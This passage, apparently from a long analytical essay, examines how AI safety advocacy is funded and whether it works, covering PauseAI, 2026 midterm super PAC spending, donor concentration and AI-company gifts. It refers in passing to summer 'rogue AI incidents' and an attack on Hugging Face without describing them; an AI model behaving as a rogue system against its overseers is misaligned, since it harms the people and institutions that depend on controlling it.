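That estimate leaves out any effect of earlier campaigning on how people reacted. Representative Greg Casar had already become worried about extinction after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Mowshowitz thinks this prepared Casar and others to respond when the incidents came. Soares could also answer lawmakers' questions within days because he already had a meeting booked. Campaigning may have a considerable effect on what people ask for after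 a crisis, even if it does little to make them notice one.

A Senate hearing on rogue AI that autumn fits this view. An observer who shares many of the campaigners' fears reported that every senator knew details of the Hugging Face attack. One senator asked whether Congress should simply ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The attack gave senators a reason to hold the hearing, but the witnesses came from groups such as METR and Apollo Research, which had used donors' money to study dangerous AI behaviour for years. If their testimony leads to a law, the donors who funded research will have as good a claim to credit as those who funded protest.

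A campaign group could measure its share of the effect by comparing places. Say that concern about AI rose from 10% to 22% of voters in cities with a PauseAI chapter and from 9% to 19% in similar cities without one. The chapters would get credit for the difference between the two rises:

(22 − 10) − (19 − 9) = 2 percentage points

These figures are invented. A real comparison would also have to account for chapters starting in places where people were already inclined to worry, since those people might react more strongly to the same news.

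### What the super PACs spent

The 2026 midterms are a larger test of whether political spending changes policy, though none of the money paid for a pause campaign. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a count cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future, the industry's network, wanted light regulation and one set of national rules that would override state laws. Public First, backed by Anthropic, wanted stronger safeguards.

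Leading the Future had spent only $28.4 million by mid-October, as Hashim and Irwin reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). It spent $8.2 million of that opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million to support him.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, of which $21.3 million (42%) went to the race between Bores and his Democratic rivals. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

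Two estimates of the final totals differ, but in both, the side that wanted more safeguards spent more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and that Public First, by its own figures, spent $63 million. Gage's count of official filings up to 6 November gives $44.4 million for the safety side and $27.9 million for the industry side, the latter slightly less than Hashim and Irwin had reported three weeks earlier. Some of the gap between the estimates probably comes from what each includes, since Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

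Two newer groups tried to make the AI industry's political spending unpopular. By mid-October, Guardrails Alliance had spent $1.2 million against candidates whom Leading the Future supported. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million in spending against Republicans in close races.

### Winners and losers

| Group | Result in the 2026 congressional races |
|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, many of them in safe seats |
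| Public First | 10 of the 17 candidates it backed won |
| Guardrails Alliance | All 5 candidates it opposed in the general election lost |
| Tomorrow Together | All 6 candidates it opposed lost |

The success rates are weak evidence of whether the money worked, because a group can win almost every time by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Leading the Future spent mostly in safe seats and did badly in close races. The candidate it backed most heavily in the general election was Darline Graham, a Republican running for Senate in South Carolina. It and an allied super PAC spent $4.8 million on her, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", and she lost by 51.1% to 46.7% in a strongly Republican state.

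Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with defeating all eleven of their targets, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted, so ten people lost. Nine of them were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that wave. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat. A swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, but one race is too few to show that the spending caused it.

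Public First provides the best comparison because it backed candidates from both parties for the same reason. Gage names nine of those who ran in the general election. All four Democrats won, and four of the five Republicans lost. Public First's Republicans should have done better if its money had been decisive, so party seems to have mattered much more.

The two networks also backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th district. Public First spent $857,426 on the Republican, Scott Singer, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $259,574 on Representative Jared Moskowitz. Moskowitz won by 51.5% to 46.4%. The industry network spent less than a third as much as Public First, but Moskowitz was the incumbent, and his party was gaining seats nationally.

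Leading the Future's most prominent success was the defeat of Bores, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The industry removed a skilled opponent but probably did not gain a friendly vote. The defeat may still have frightened other legislators who were considering writing AI laws, though there would be no public record of that.

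Leading the Future also lost support because of the race. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. The gift would have been about 40 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. The employees' objections are a well-documented cause of the withdrawal, but Hashim and Irwin attribute most of the network's trouble to the rogue AI incidents and the public reaction to them.

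On the same day, voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from bans to rules on zoning and approval. Cato generally opposes regulation, but those details matter in judging whether the results show support for a pause. Someone who votes against a nearby data centre because of its noise may not object to one in another county, or to the models trained there.

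### From seats to laws

The election improved the prospects for AI legislation but did not itself produce any. *The United States Turns Against the Silicon Valley Moguls*, an article by Miller and Morris published in Arabic, reports that Democrats won both the House and the Senate. It quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, who wants her party to put halting advanced AI development at the top of its agenda from the first day. In Michigan, the Democratic Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed defeated his Republican opponent three weeks after calling for a ban on superintelligent AI.

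These demands are similar to PauseAI's, and they now come from people who will vote on federal laws. PauseAI US has pressed Congress for years and may have made such demands easier to voice. But El-Sayed spoke after the summer's incidents, when fear of AI was already helping candidates, so donors have reason to be cautious about crediting any one group.

Blocking a law is much easier than passing one. In the Senate, opponents can usually hold up a bill unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. If the bill passes Congress, the president can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Leading the Future lost its closest races, but it could still achieve its main aim if its allies delay or weaken a bill.

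Supporting a candidate doesn't guarantee their vote on AI policy either. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. The group also supported Representative Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, with $200,000. Public First faces the same uncertainty about the winning candidates it backed. Two of them, Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, wrote far-reaching state AI laws, so their records are a better guide to how they will vote than a campaign promise.

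### What a result costs

Published estimates of the cost-effectiveness of AI advocacy rest mostly on guesses. Using his own inputs, Dickens estimated in a 2024 model that policy work was about three times as cost-effective as technical research. If the value of policy work is proportional to its chance of influencing a government, cutting that chance to a tenth would make research more than three times as cost-effective as policy work.

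The letter to Google DeepMind gives a concrete case, because the cost is roughly known. PauseAI UK spends about £100,000 a year. Charge that whole year to the letter, and suppose there is a 10% chance that it caused Google to give AISI early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The expected cost of securing that access is

£100,000 / 0.10 = £1 million

If the letter was certainly the cause of the early access, the cost was £100,000. The cost rises to £1 million if there was a 10% chance that the letter was the cause, and to £10 million if there was a 1% chance. All three figures are too high, because the same money also paid for the chapter's other work that year. A donor who thinks early access to one model is worth £1 million to the public would consider the money well spent at the 10% estimate but not at the 1% estimate.

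Estimates of what election spending achieved depend just as much on how much influence is assumed. Public First's $63 million works out to $6.3 million per seat if it decided the races of all ten of its winners, and $63 million if it decided only one. The wave makes the higher figure more plausible, and if none of the ten needed the help, the money won no seats.

For a treaty the inputs are far less certain. Take PauseAI's middle budget of $1 million a year for three years, and call the total C. Let p be the chance that this money makes the difference between a treaty and no treaty, and r the number of percentage points by which a treaty would lower the risk of catastrophe. The cost of lowering the risk by one point is

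C / (p × r)

With C = $3 million, p = 1 in 1,000 and r = 10, the answer is $300 million. For comparison, suppose the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026 lowers the risk by one point.

| Chance that PauseAI's money secures a treaty | Cost of lowering the risk by one point | Compared with $1 billion for the same reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $30 million | 33 times as cost-effective |
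| 1 in 1,000 | $300 million | 3.3 times as cost-effective |
| 1 in 10,000 | $3 billion | A third as cost-effective |

Nobody can tell which row is right from a 300-person march or a letter with 60 signatures. The rain studies don't help much, since they measure votes gained by movements hundreds of times larger. Someone who already believes in protest can therefore choose 1 in 100, and a sceptic can choose 1 in 10,000, because both figures are consistent with what PauseAI has done so far.

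If the same $3 million also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a botched national pause that raised the risk by five points, the expected reduction in risk in the middle row would fall by half, and the cost of a one-point reduction would double to $600 million. The gift would be harmful on average in the bottom row, where the campaign has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of securing a treaty.

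## Dependence on a few donors

PauseAI's results are open to interpretation, so its survival depends largely on which funders assess them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supplied about 59% of the money on PauseAI's donor list, and one foundation supplies most of the philanthropic money in AI safety. Critics of the movement take this as proof that a few rich people have paid for a public panic. Campaigners worry that a single funder's refusal can close an organisation.

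### How concentrated the money is

Excluding FLI's €422,961, the funding on PauseAI's list totals about €292,000 over roughly three years, or about $110,000 a year. That is a little over a third of the $300,000 a year that PauseAI says it needs to survive.

Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of a market and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would make the market just as concentrated:

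N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

If one donor's share is 0.59, N can be at most 1 / 0.59², or about 2.9. However many small gifts made up the rest of PauseAI's income, it depended on its biggest donor at least as much as a group with three equal donors would.

Funding for the field as a whole is even more concentrated. Four philanthropic funders have totals for 2025 that can be compared. The figure for Macroscopic Ventures, a non-profit concerned with conflict, misuse of AI and the welfare of AI systems, comes from EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

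| Funder | 2025 total | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (AI safety, security and fieldbuilding) | $351 million | 79% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $34 million | 8% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million | 7% |
| FLI (grants to other charities) | $27 million | 6% |

For these four funders, N is about 1.6. The table leaves out individual donors and foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, and including them would lower Coefficient Giving's share. But some of the money from the three smaller funders went to work other than AI safety, and removing it would raise that share.

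Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture and has spent years mapping the groups that warn about AI, found a similar share using a different method. In her October 2026 map, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 71% of a total of $2.879 billion. That total includes past grants, transfers, recommendations and projected sums, so it does not measure money spent. Recommendations may never be paid in full, and projections may turn out wrong. Transfers can also lead to double counting. Buterin gave to FLI, which gave to PauseAI, so adding both gifts would count the same €422,961 twice.

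Coefficient Giving's 71% share of the map's total is about $2.04 billion. Longterm Wiki cites an outside count of $336 million in AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024. Adding the $351 million committed in 2025 and the full $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit in 2026 gives $1.69 billion, about $350 million less than the map's figure. The older count may have missed grants, or Weiss-Blatt may define the field more broadly. Either way, the October 2026 figure of $2.04 billion probably includes a good deal of money that nobody had yet received.

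A total for philanthropy also leaves out the safety teams inside AI companies, government programmes such as AISI's Alignment Project, and the unpaid work that groups like PauseAI depend on. The 71% figure is therefore more useful than the $2.879 billion. By two different calculations, one funder provides well over half of the philanthropic money.

The *New York Post* reported a much larger figure from the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, which claimed that a network around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the story deceptive. By the Bull Moose Project's own account, only $611 million, about a tenth of the money spent, went to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations. Most of the rest probably went to other causes. Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that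 the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving has gone to global health, including work on malaria and clean water.

### How a few funders shape the work

When SFF turned PauseAI US down in its main 2024 round, Elmore had to appeal to the public. One refusal would matter less in a field with many independent funders. Suppose a group applies to three funders, each with a 50% chance of saying yes. If they decide independently, the chance that all three refuse is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If all three follow the advice of the same adviser, the chance is 50%, the same as for a single application.

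Real funders fall somewhere between these two cases. Tallinn, for instance, has a role in both SFF and FLI. Lightcone Commons, a grant programme announced in 2026, plans four rounds a year and a quicker application, which should help groups that can't wait a year to reapply. But it uses the same selection process as SFF, and its first money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. A group that SFF's recommenders rejected may therefore get different recommenders at Lightcone Commons but much the same donors.

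The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has received $6.5 million from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Recommendations for Tallinn's money include another $1.1 million for the center. All three donors are on Weiss-Blatt's short list of the field's biggest. They may be copying one another, or each may have looked at the organisation and liked it.

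Coefficient Giving's preferences matter most because nobody else could replace its money. People who advise donors say that concern for its reputation makes it wary of politically charged work. Asked about its AI grants in 2025, a spokesperson told *Fortune* that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work to help manage those risks". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told the news site Semafor that the name of effective altruism "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", according to The Next Web. Given these statements, Coefficient Giving is unlikely to want its name on a protest outside an AI company, but in neither of them did it cite reputation as a reason for refusing to fund a pause campaign.

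A simpler reason may be that Coefficient Giving disagrees with PauseAI's goal. Tuna told Forbes India that early accidents had led to nuclear power being "essentially regulated out of existence" in the United States, and that thoughtful rules, introduced sooner, could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. She wants AI to avoid the same fate, and she may think the treaty PauseAI wants would restrict AI in a similar way. If so, campaigners won't win Coefficient Giving over by being more polite.

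Advocacy groups have an obvious incentive to change their message to suit a likely donor. If a charity thinks it has a 60% chance of winning a $300,000 grant by calling for "responsible development" and only a 20% chance by calling for a "pause", the milder phrase adds $120,000 to its expected income. It is hard to show that groups respond to this incentive, because one that did would seldom admit it, and its new message might be sincere.

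PauseAI was demanding a pause in May 2023, long before FLI's money arrived in 2025, so FLI seems to have found a group that already shared its view rather than influenced the group's position. Donors' choices still affect which messages the public hears, because groups that no donor agrees with stay small or shut down.

A large funder can also sustain useful work before anyone else sees its value. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Coefficient Giving helped start and still funds Redwood Research, which later helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. A field of small, cautious donors might not have paid for Redwood's early years. The public now relies on one foundation's foresight for some of its independent investigators, and so far this has worked fairly well.

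### What happened when FTX failed

FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022. He had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, and AI safety groups had made plans that relied on his money. The staff of his charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, resigned the same week and warned that the fund would probably be unable to pay many of the grants it had promised.

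Groups that had already received their grants also risked having to return them. GZERO Media reported during Bankman-Fried's trial that FTX's new managers were considering whether they could reclaim the $6.5 million he had given the Center for AI Safety in 2022. Effective Ventures, another charity, agreed to return its FTX donations.

Having to repay a grant is worse than losing a future one. A charity with $700,000 in the bank that spends $50,000 a month can operate for 14 months. If a court makes it return $500,000, it can operate for only four. PauseAI had four months of funding left in June 2026 after an ordinary funding shortage.

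A donor's disgrace can also damage people who did not have to repay anything. Bankman-Fried's money backed Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the primary. Some effective altruists think the support hurt him even before FTX collapsed, because voters could see that one rich outsider was paying for so much of the campaign.

FTX's failure removed one large funder and left the others with a bigger share of the remaining funding. Another shock might affect several funders at once. Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, suspects that both Tallinn and Moskovitz have much of their wealth tied to AI (Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). If he is right, a fall in AI companies' value could hurt both, and a charity funded by the two of them would be less protected than it appears.

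### The claim that donors manufactured the fear

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known attack on these donors in November 2025, when he argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's research. She had documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. By her count, the four had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. She called the resulting movement "top down".

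The critics can point to real spending on people who shape opinion and policy.

- FLI spent $5.8 million on media and outreach in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's accounts. That is about 29 times PauseAI's average annual budget.
- ControlAI and other safety groups pay YouTube creators, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.
- The Tarbell Center, to which Coefficient Giving has made a grant, pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI at news organisations such as NBC News, Bloomberg and *The Guardian* for up to two years. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account in a conservative newsletter, treats this as buying coverage.
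- Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of Horizon fellows. Later fellows worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal departments.

None of this was illegal, and much of it was public. The critics' best argument is that a voter who watches a video, reads a news story and hears a congressional aide explain the danger may think three people reached the same conclusion independently, when one foundation helped pay two of them. This argument would still have force if what all three said were true.

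Sacks makes a stronger claim than his evidence supports. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money". The two countries differ in too many other ways for the polling to show this. People in China have seen incomes rise quickly alongside new technology, and the state limits criticism of its plans. A better test would compare the United States with other rich democracies where these donors spend little. Sacks also had his own interests at stake, since his firm invests in technology companies. By April 2026 he had left his post and launched an AI super PAC.

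Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than the extinction risk that these donors talk about. That was a good reply in 2025, but it is weaker now. By autumn 2026, polling found that nearly two-thirds of American voters thought AI could threaten humanity's survival, though even more expected mass job losses.

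The change in opinion about data centres is harder for Sacks to explain. Fortune (2026) reports that three separate pollsters and trackers dated it to February and March 2026, when a roughly even three-way split became majority opposition. That was months before the attack on Hugging Face. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices, which have little to do with losing control of a superintelligent system. Household bills explain the opposition better than grants from donors worried about extinction do, though those donors may welcome it.

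Coxon's resignation also fits the theory poorly. His post got more than 100 million views on X in a day, and the newsletter Obsolete argues that no paid campaign could do that, or the AI industry would have bought itself a better image. This is persuasive about the post itself, but years of funded articles and videos may still have made readers more willing to believe him.

Many of the experts who worry about AI don't depend on these donors. Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in Astral Codex Ten, responds to a different accusation, that AI companies spread the fear to help their business. It cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. It also mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. A donor can pay to make such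 people better known, but it would be odd to say a donor invented their opinions.

What the budgets show depends on whether critics are accusing PauseAI or the whole network. PauseAI's spending in its first three years was only about 1% of what Leading the Future spent on the 2026 elections, so the ​charge that PauseAI bought public opinion is absurd. (In August, Common Dreams (2026) quoted a projection of $200 million for Leading the Future's spending, which proved far too high.) The comparison is less one-sided for the whole network. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for AI safety in 2025 was more than three times what eleven large technology companies spent on federal lobbying on all subjects. However, most of that money paid for research, security and training, which are slow and expensive ways to influence public opinion.

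The donors have probably amplified fear about AI, and they have certainly helped decide which experts reporters and officials hear from. The evidence doesn't support the claim that they created that fear.

### Irreplaceable and the paid organisers

Irreplaceable, a campaign to pause AI and place it under public control, launched on 28 August 2026. In September it was recruiting students for October walkouts at more than 100 colleges, and Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an ‘anti AI’ campaign* reported that it was offering organisers $2,000 a week. A sceptic called the campaign astroturfing, meaning that a sponsor was paying for it and passing it off as a spontaneous movement of ordinary citizens.

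Protos, a news site that mostly covers cryptocurrency, based its case on three facts. Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist for Irreplaceable, also worked for the Center for AI Safety, as *The Atlantic* had already reported. The day before the launch, the founder of an AI safety fellowship had introduced Ornstein to effective altruists and described Irreplaceable as coming out of the Center. Irreplaceable's website mentioned an education fund and an action fund but no donors.

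Trade unions and environmental groups normally pay organisers, and PauseAI would hire several if it had the money. Each of Irreplaceable's organisers was supposed to coordinate about a dozen campuses, so covering 100 colleges would take eight or nine people and cost up to $18,000 a week. PauseAI's average annual budget would cover that for about 11 weeks. Irreplaceable clearly had a serious backer, or expected to find one, but students would still have to decide for themselves whether to join the walkout.

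The stronger complaint is that Irreplaceable hasn't published a list of its donors. It presents itself as a movement of ordinary people, who can't judge that claim without knowing who funds it. Its link with the Center for AI Safety doesn't prove that the Center funds the campaign, and is even weaker evidence that Coefficient Giving does. Irreplaceable's founders also included veterans of the Sunrise Movement and 350.org, climate groups that have their own ideas about protest. The campaign could settle most of the argument by naming its funders.

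A related accusation came from the right. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* claims that Center for AI Safety staff built a supposedly grassroots movement aimed at conservatives, with a town hall tour, and did not advertise their day jobs. The newsletter is openly partisan, but if its account is correct, the staff misled the people who came to those meetings, and an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving came closer to populist campaigning than the funder's cautious reputation suggests. However, a grant doesn't show that the funder planned or approved everything the charity's employees did.

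Some of the evidence is too weak to implicate anyone. The Daily Wire found flyers at the University of North Carolina offering students $30 and a ready-made sign to protest against Sam Altman. Its reporter called the number on the flyer and got no answer. The flyers could have been printed by an AI safety group, a prankster, or someone who wanted protesters to seem paid.

Campaigners make similar accusations against the industry. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes a news site called Acutus with an apparently invented reporter. Soon after the attack on Altman's home, the site accused safety advocates of "anti-technology extremism". PauseAI suggests that the site is linked to OpenAI. PauseAI is a party to the dispute, so donors should want as much proof of this as of the claims about Irreplaceable.

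The groups differ a good deal in what they let the public see.

| Organisation | What it discloses about its donors |
|---|---|
| PauseAI | A list of who gave how much |
| FLI | Its largest donor, some early ones, and audited spending |
| Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress | Every gift of $70,000 or more, with the date |
| Irreplaceable | No names when Protos reported on it |
| Leading the Future | Donors to its super PACs, because the law requires it |

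By this test PauseAI is among the most open groups, and the accusation of hidden money doesn't fit it well. The industry's super PACs are also more open than Irreplaceable, because their disclosures let outsiders trace their money. The journalist Molly White, for example, used such disclosures to show that two AI super PACs had spent nearly $10 million against each other before a single New York primary.

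### Ways to spread the risk

Small donors are the most obvious remedy. They decide separately, so they are unlikely to all stop giving at once, and a movement they fund is hard to dismiss as a billionaire's project. But many gifts don't guarantee a broad base. FLI has received more than 1,800 donations since its founding in 2014, and Buterin is still its largest donor "by far". Some groups also refuse small gifts. ControlAI, for instance, has been accepting only donations of $100,000 or more, which saves it from fundraising among the public but keeps it dependent on the rich.

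PauseAI France has gone furthest with paid membership, though it probably raises modest sums. At an assumed €10 a month, its hundred or so members would bring in about €12,000 a year, and PauseAI would need about 3,500 such members to replace FLI's 2025 funding. Fees can keep a chapter running and limit the damage if the international office closes, but they are a slow way to fund that office. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's appeal pointed out that the local chapters already run mostly by themselves, but asked what would happen to their projects if the central organisation disappeared.

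In regranting, a rich donor lets other people decide where some of the money goes. SFF's recommenders allocate Tallinn's money this way, and FLI allocates Buterin's. An unpopular group can then approach more people and needs only one or two of them to be enthusiastic. The money still comes from the same few fortunes, so regranting would not have protected a charity from FTX's collapse if FTX funded its regranter.

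Coefficient Giving says it changed its name partly to reflect a "growing multidonor orientation", and in 2025 it more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). It directed more than $1 billion across all its causes that year. Having more donors would make the field's funding more secure if one of them lost a fortune. But a group that Coefficient Giving's staff dislike is no better off if all the donors follow the staff's advice. PauseAI needs donors who will disagree with the largest funder, and *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* encourages readers to do so when they think another cause is better, even an obscure one.

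A published donor list shows whether a group depends on a few donors, though it raises no money itself. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists five grants from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, totaling $34.6 million, of which $22.7 million came in October 2026. Readers of Epoch AI's work on AI progress can see who funds it and decide whether that matters.

A charity can also cap any one donor's share of its income at half, as some do. To do this and keep all of FLI's grant, PauseAI would have needed about €131,000 more from other donors. The cap is easy to follow when several funders are competing to support a group, but in 2025 PauseAI had only one large funder and would have had to turn away money it needed.

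## Money from AI companies and their staff

PauseAI had only one large donor in 2025. Most of the people rich enough to become a second large donor to a group like this may soon be people who made their money from AI. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and its founders and staff have promised to give much of their stock away. Money from AI already reaches safety and advocacy groups in several ways, which differ in who decides where it goes.

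| Source of the money | Example | Who chooses the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company | Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action | Its executives |
| Employees | OpenAI employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance | Each employee |
| Investors in AI companies | Tallinn's grants through SFF | The investor, or advisers he appoints |

### What Moskovitz and Tallinn own

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Anthropic's announcement also lists Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic Ventures, as investors. Early Anthropic investors therefore include Macroscopic Ventures and backers of Coefficient Giving and SFF. These three funders supplied about 94% of the money in the previous section's comparison of four funders. FLI takes no money from AI companies, but Tallinn sits on its board.

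It is less clear how much each man still holds. Press reports in 2025 valued Moskovitz's stake at about $500 million and said he had moved it into a non-profit vehicle, so that any gain would go to charity. That removes most of his personal conflict of interest, though the amount he can give away may still depend on Anthropic's success. Open Philanthropy also has family and career ties to Anthropic through its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and went to work there in 2025.

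Tallinn was also an early investor in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. SFF's recommenders partly separate his grants from his investments, though he decides the final amounts. His record is good evidence that an investor in an AI company can still support campaigns against it. He signed FLI's 2023 open letter, which applied to Anthropic too, and SFF made small grants to PauseAI US.

Shares may influence an individual donor less than critics assume. Let p be the chance that a campaign causes a pause, d the fraction by which a pause would cut the value of AI shares, and V the value of the shares somebody owns. The campaign's expected cost to that person is

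p × d × V

Suppose p is 1 in 1,000 and d is one half.

| Owner | Value of shares | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer | $10 million | $5,000 |
| A foundation | $500 million | $250,000 |
| All of Anthropic's shareholders | $1.5 trillion | $750 million |

Another $5,000 would make little difference to an engineer who was ready to give $100,000 to the campaign. Executives who answer to all the shareholders have a much stronger reason to avoid the campaign. On this reasoning, donors and journalists should scrutinize gifts from companies more than those from their staff.

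A fall in AI companies' share prices is a more practical danger for charities. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of these companies now depends on their valuations. Coefficient Giving funds investigators such as Redwood Research, and its chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. A serious accident could lower share prices and reduce funding for investigators when the public most needs them.

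### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Public First Action is a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded it. It supports three super PACs. Defending Our Values backs Republicans, Jobs and Democracy backs Democrats, and Public First backs candidates from both parties.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) explained the first gift by saying that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards, while few organised efforts existed on the other side. The company barred the group from using either gift to influence the election of any candidate, as it stated in July (Anthropic, 2026). The February announcement did not mention this restriction, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates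 Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as support for candidates.

The restriction is less effective than it seems, because a group can shift its other money to whatever the gift can't fund. Suppose a group has $30 million from other donors and plans to spend $10 million on public education and $20 million on elections. A company then gives it $20 million for education only. The group can now pay for all its education work with the company's gift and spend the whole $30 million on elections. This raises its election spending by half, even though none of the company's money goes to candidates.

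Anthropic is a large donor to Public First Action but apparently didn't provide most of its money. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on 30 June that the group had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days. By then Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, less than a quarter of the total. Adding its July gift to both its own contribution and the group's total puts its share below 40%. If the network followed Anthropic's terms, other donors also paid for all of the $63 million it says it spent on the midterms.

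Public First Action has not named most of those donors. Before Anthropic's second gift, the group passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Anthropic was the group's only publicly named donor, and its money could not be used for elections, so all of the $5.5 million must have come from donors whose names were not public. The group told Transformer that it does not comment on its donors.

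This looks bad for an organisation that lists "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policies. Its main opponent, Leading the Future's super PAC, names all its donors, although it also funds a separate group that doesn't. Transformer concedes that the two kinds of transparency serve different purposes, since AI transparency helps the public judge whether a model is dangerous and donor transparency helps prevent corruption. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 directly to the network's PACs, said the arrangement seemed "pretty standard". It is standard in Washington, but it makes the group's ties to the industry impossible to measure, because the unnamed donors might be Anthropic employees or people with no connection to any AI company.

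### Gifts from Anthropic's staff

Employees who give directly to a super PAC cannot stay anonymous. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC. Unlike the company's gifts, his money can pay for election advertising.

Reports of how much other employees gave range from $1.26 million to $2.2 million. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic staff gave a super PAC millions* (2026) compared press coverage with election filings and found that four donors besides Amodei gave a total of $2,149,900. The largest gifts came from Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000) and Jan Leike ($400,000), who leads alignment research at the company. With Amodei's gift, the total is about $3.15 million, or 5% of what the network says it spent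 on the midterms. An AI system writes The Stochastic Parrot's articles, so the exact figures are worth checking against the filings.

Days before the November election, Anthropic also gave $900,000 to California Democratic committees and voter-turnout efforts, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026). A party spokeswoman said the money would help elect Democrats "up and down the ballot". Anthropic is therefore willing to fund election work, and its gifts to Public First Action stay out of elections because of the terms it set for them.

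### OpenAI employees and Guardrails Alliance

Seven OpenAI employees and one former employee gave money to Guardrails Alliance, which opposed candidates backed by the political network Leading the Future, according to Omni's *Anställda på Open AI gav pengar till motståndsgrupp*, a Swedish summary of a *Wired* report. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future.

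The largest of these gifts, $200,000, came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked at OpenAI since 2022 on reducing the harm AI could do to society. He had come to fear that this research would be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies responsible, which is close to Dickens's argument for advocacy.

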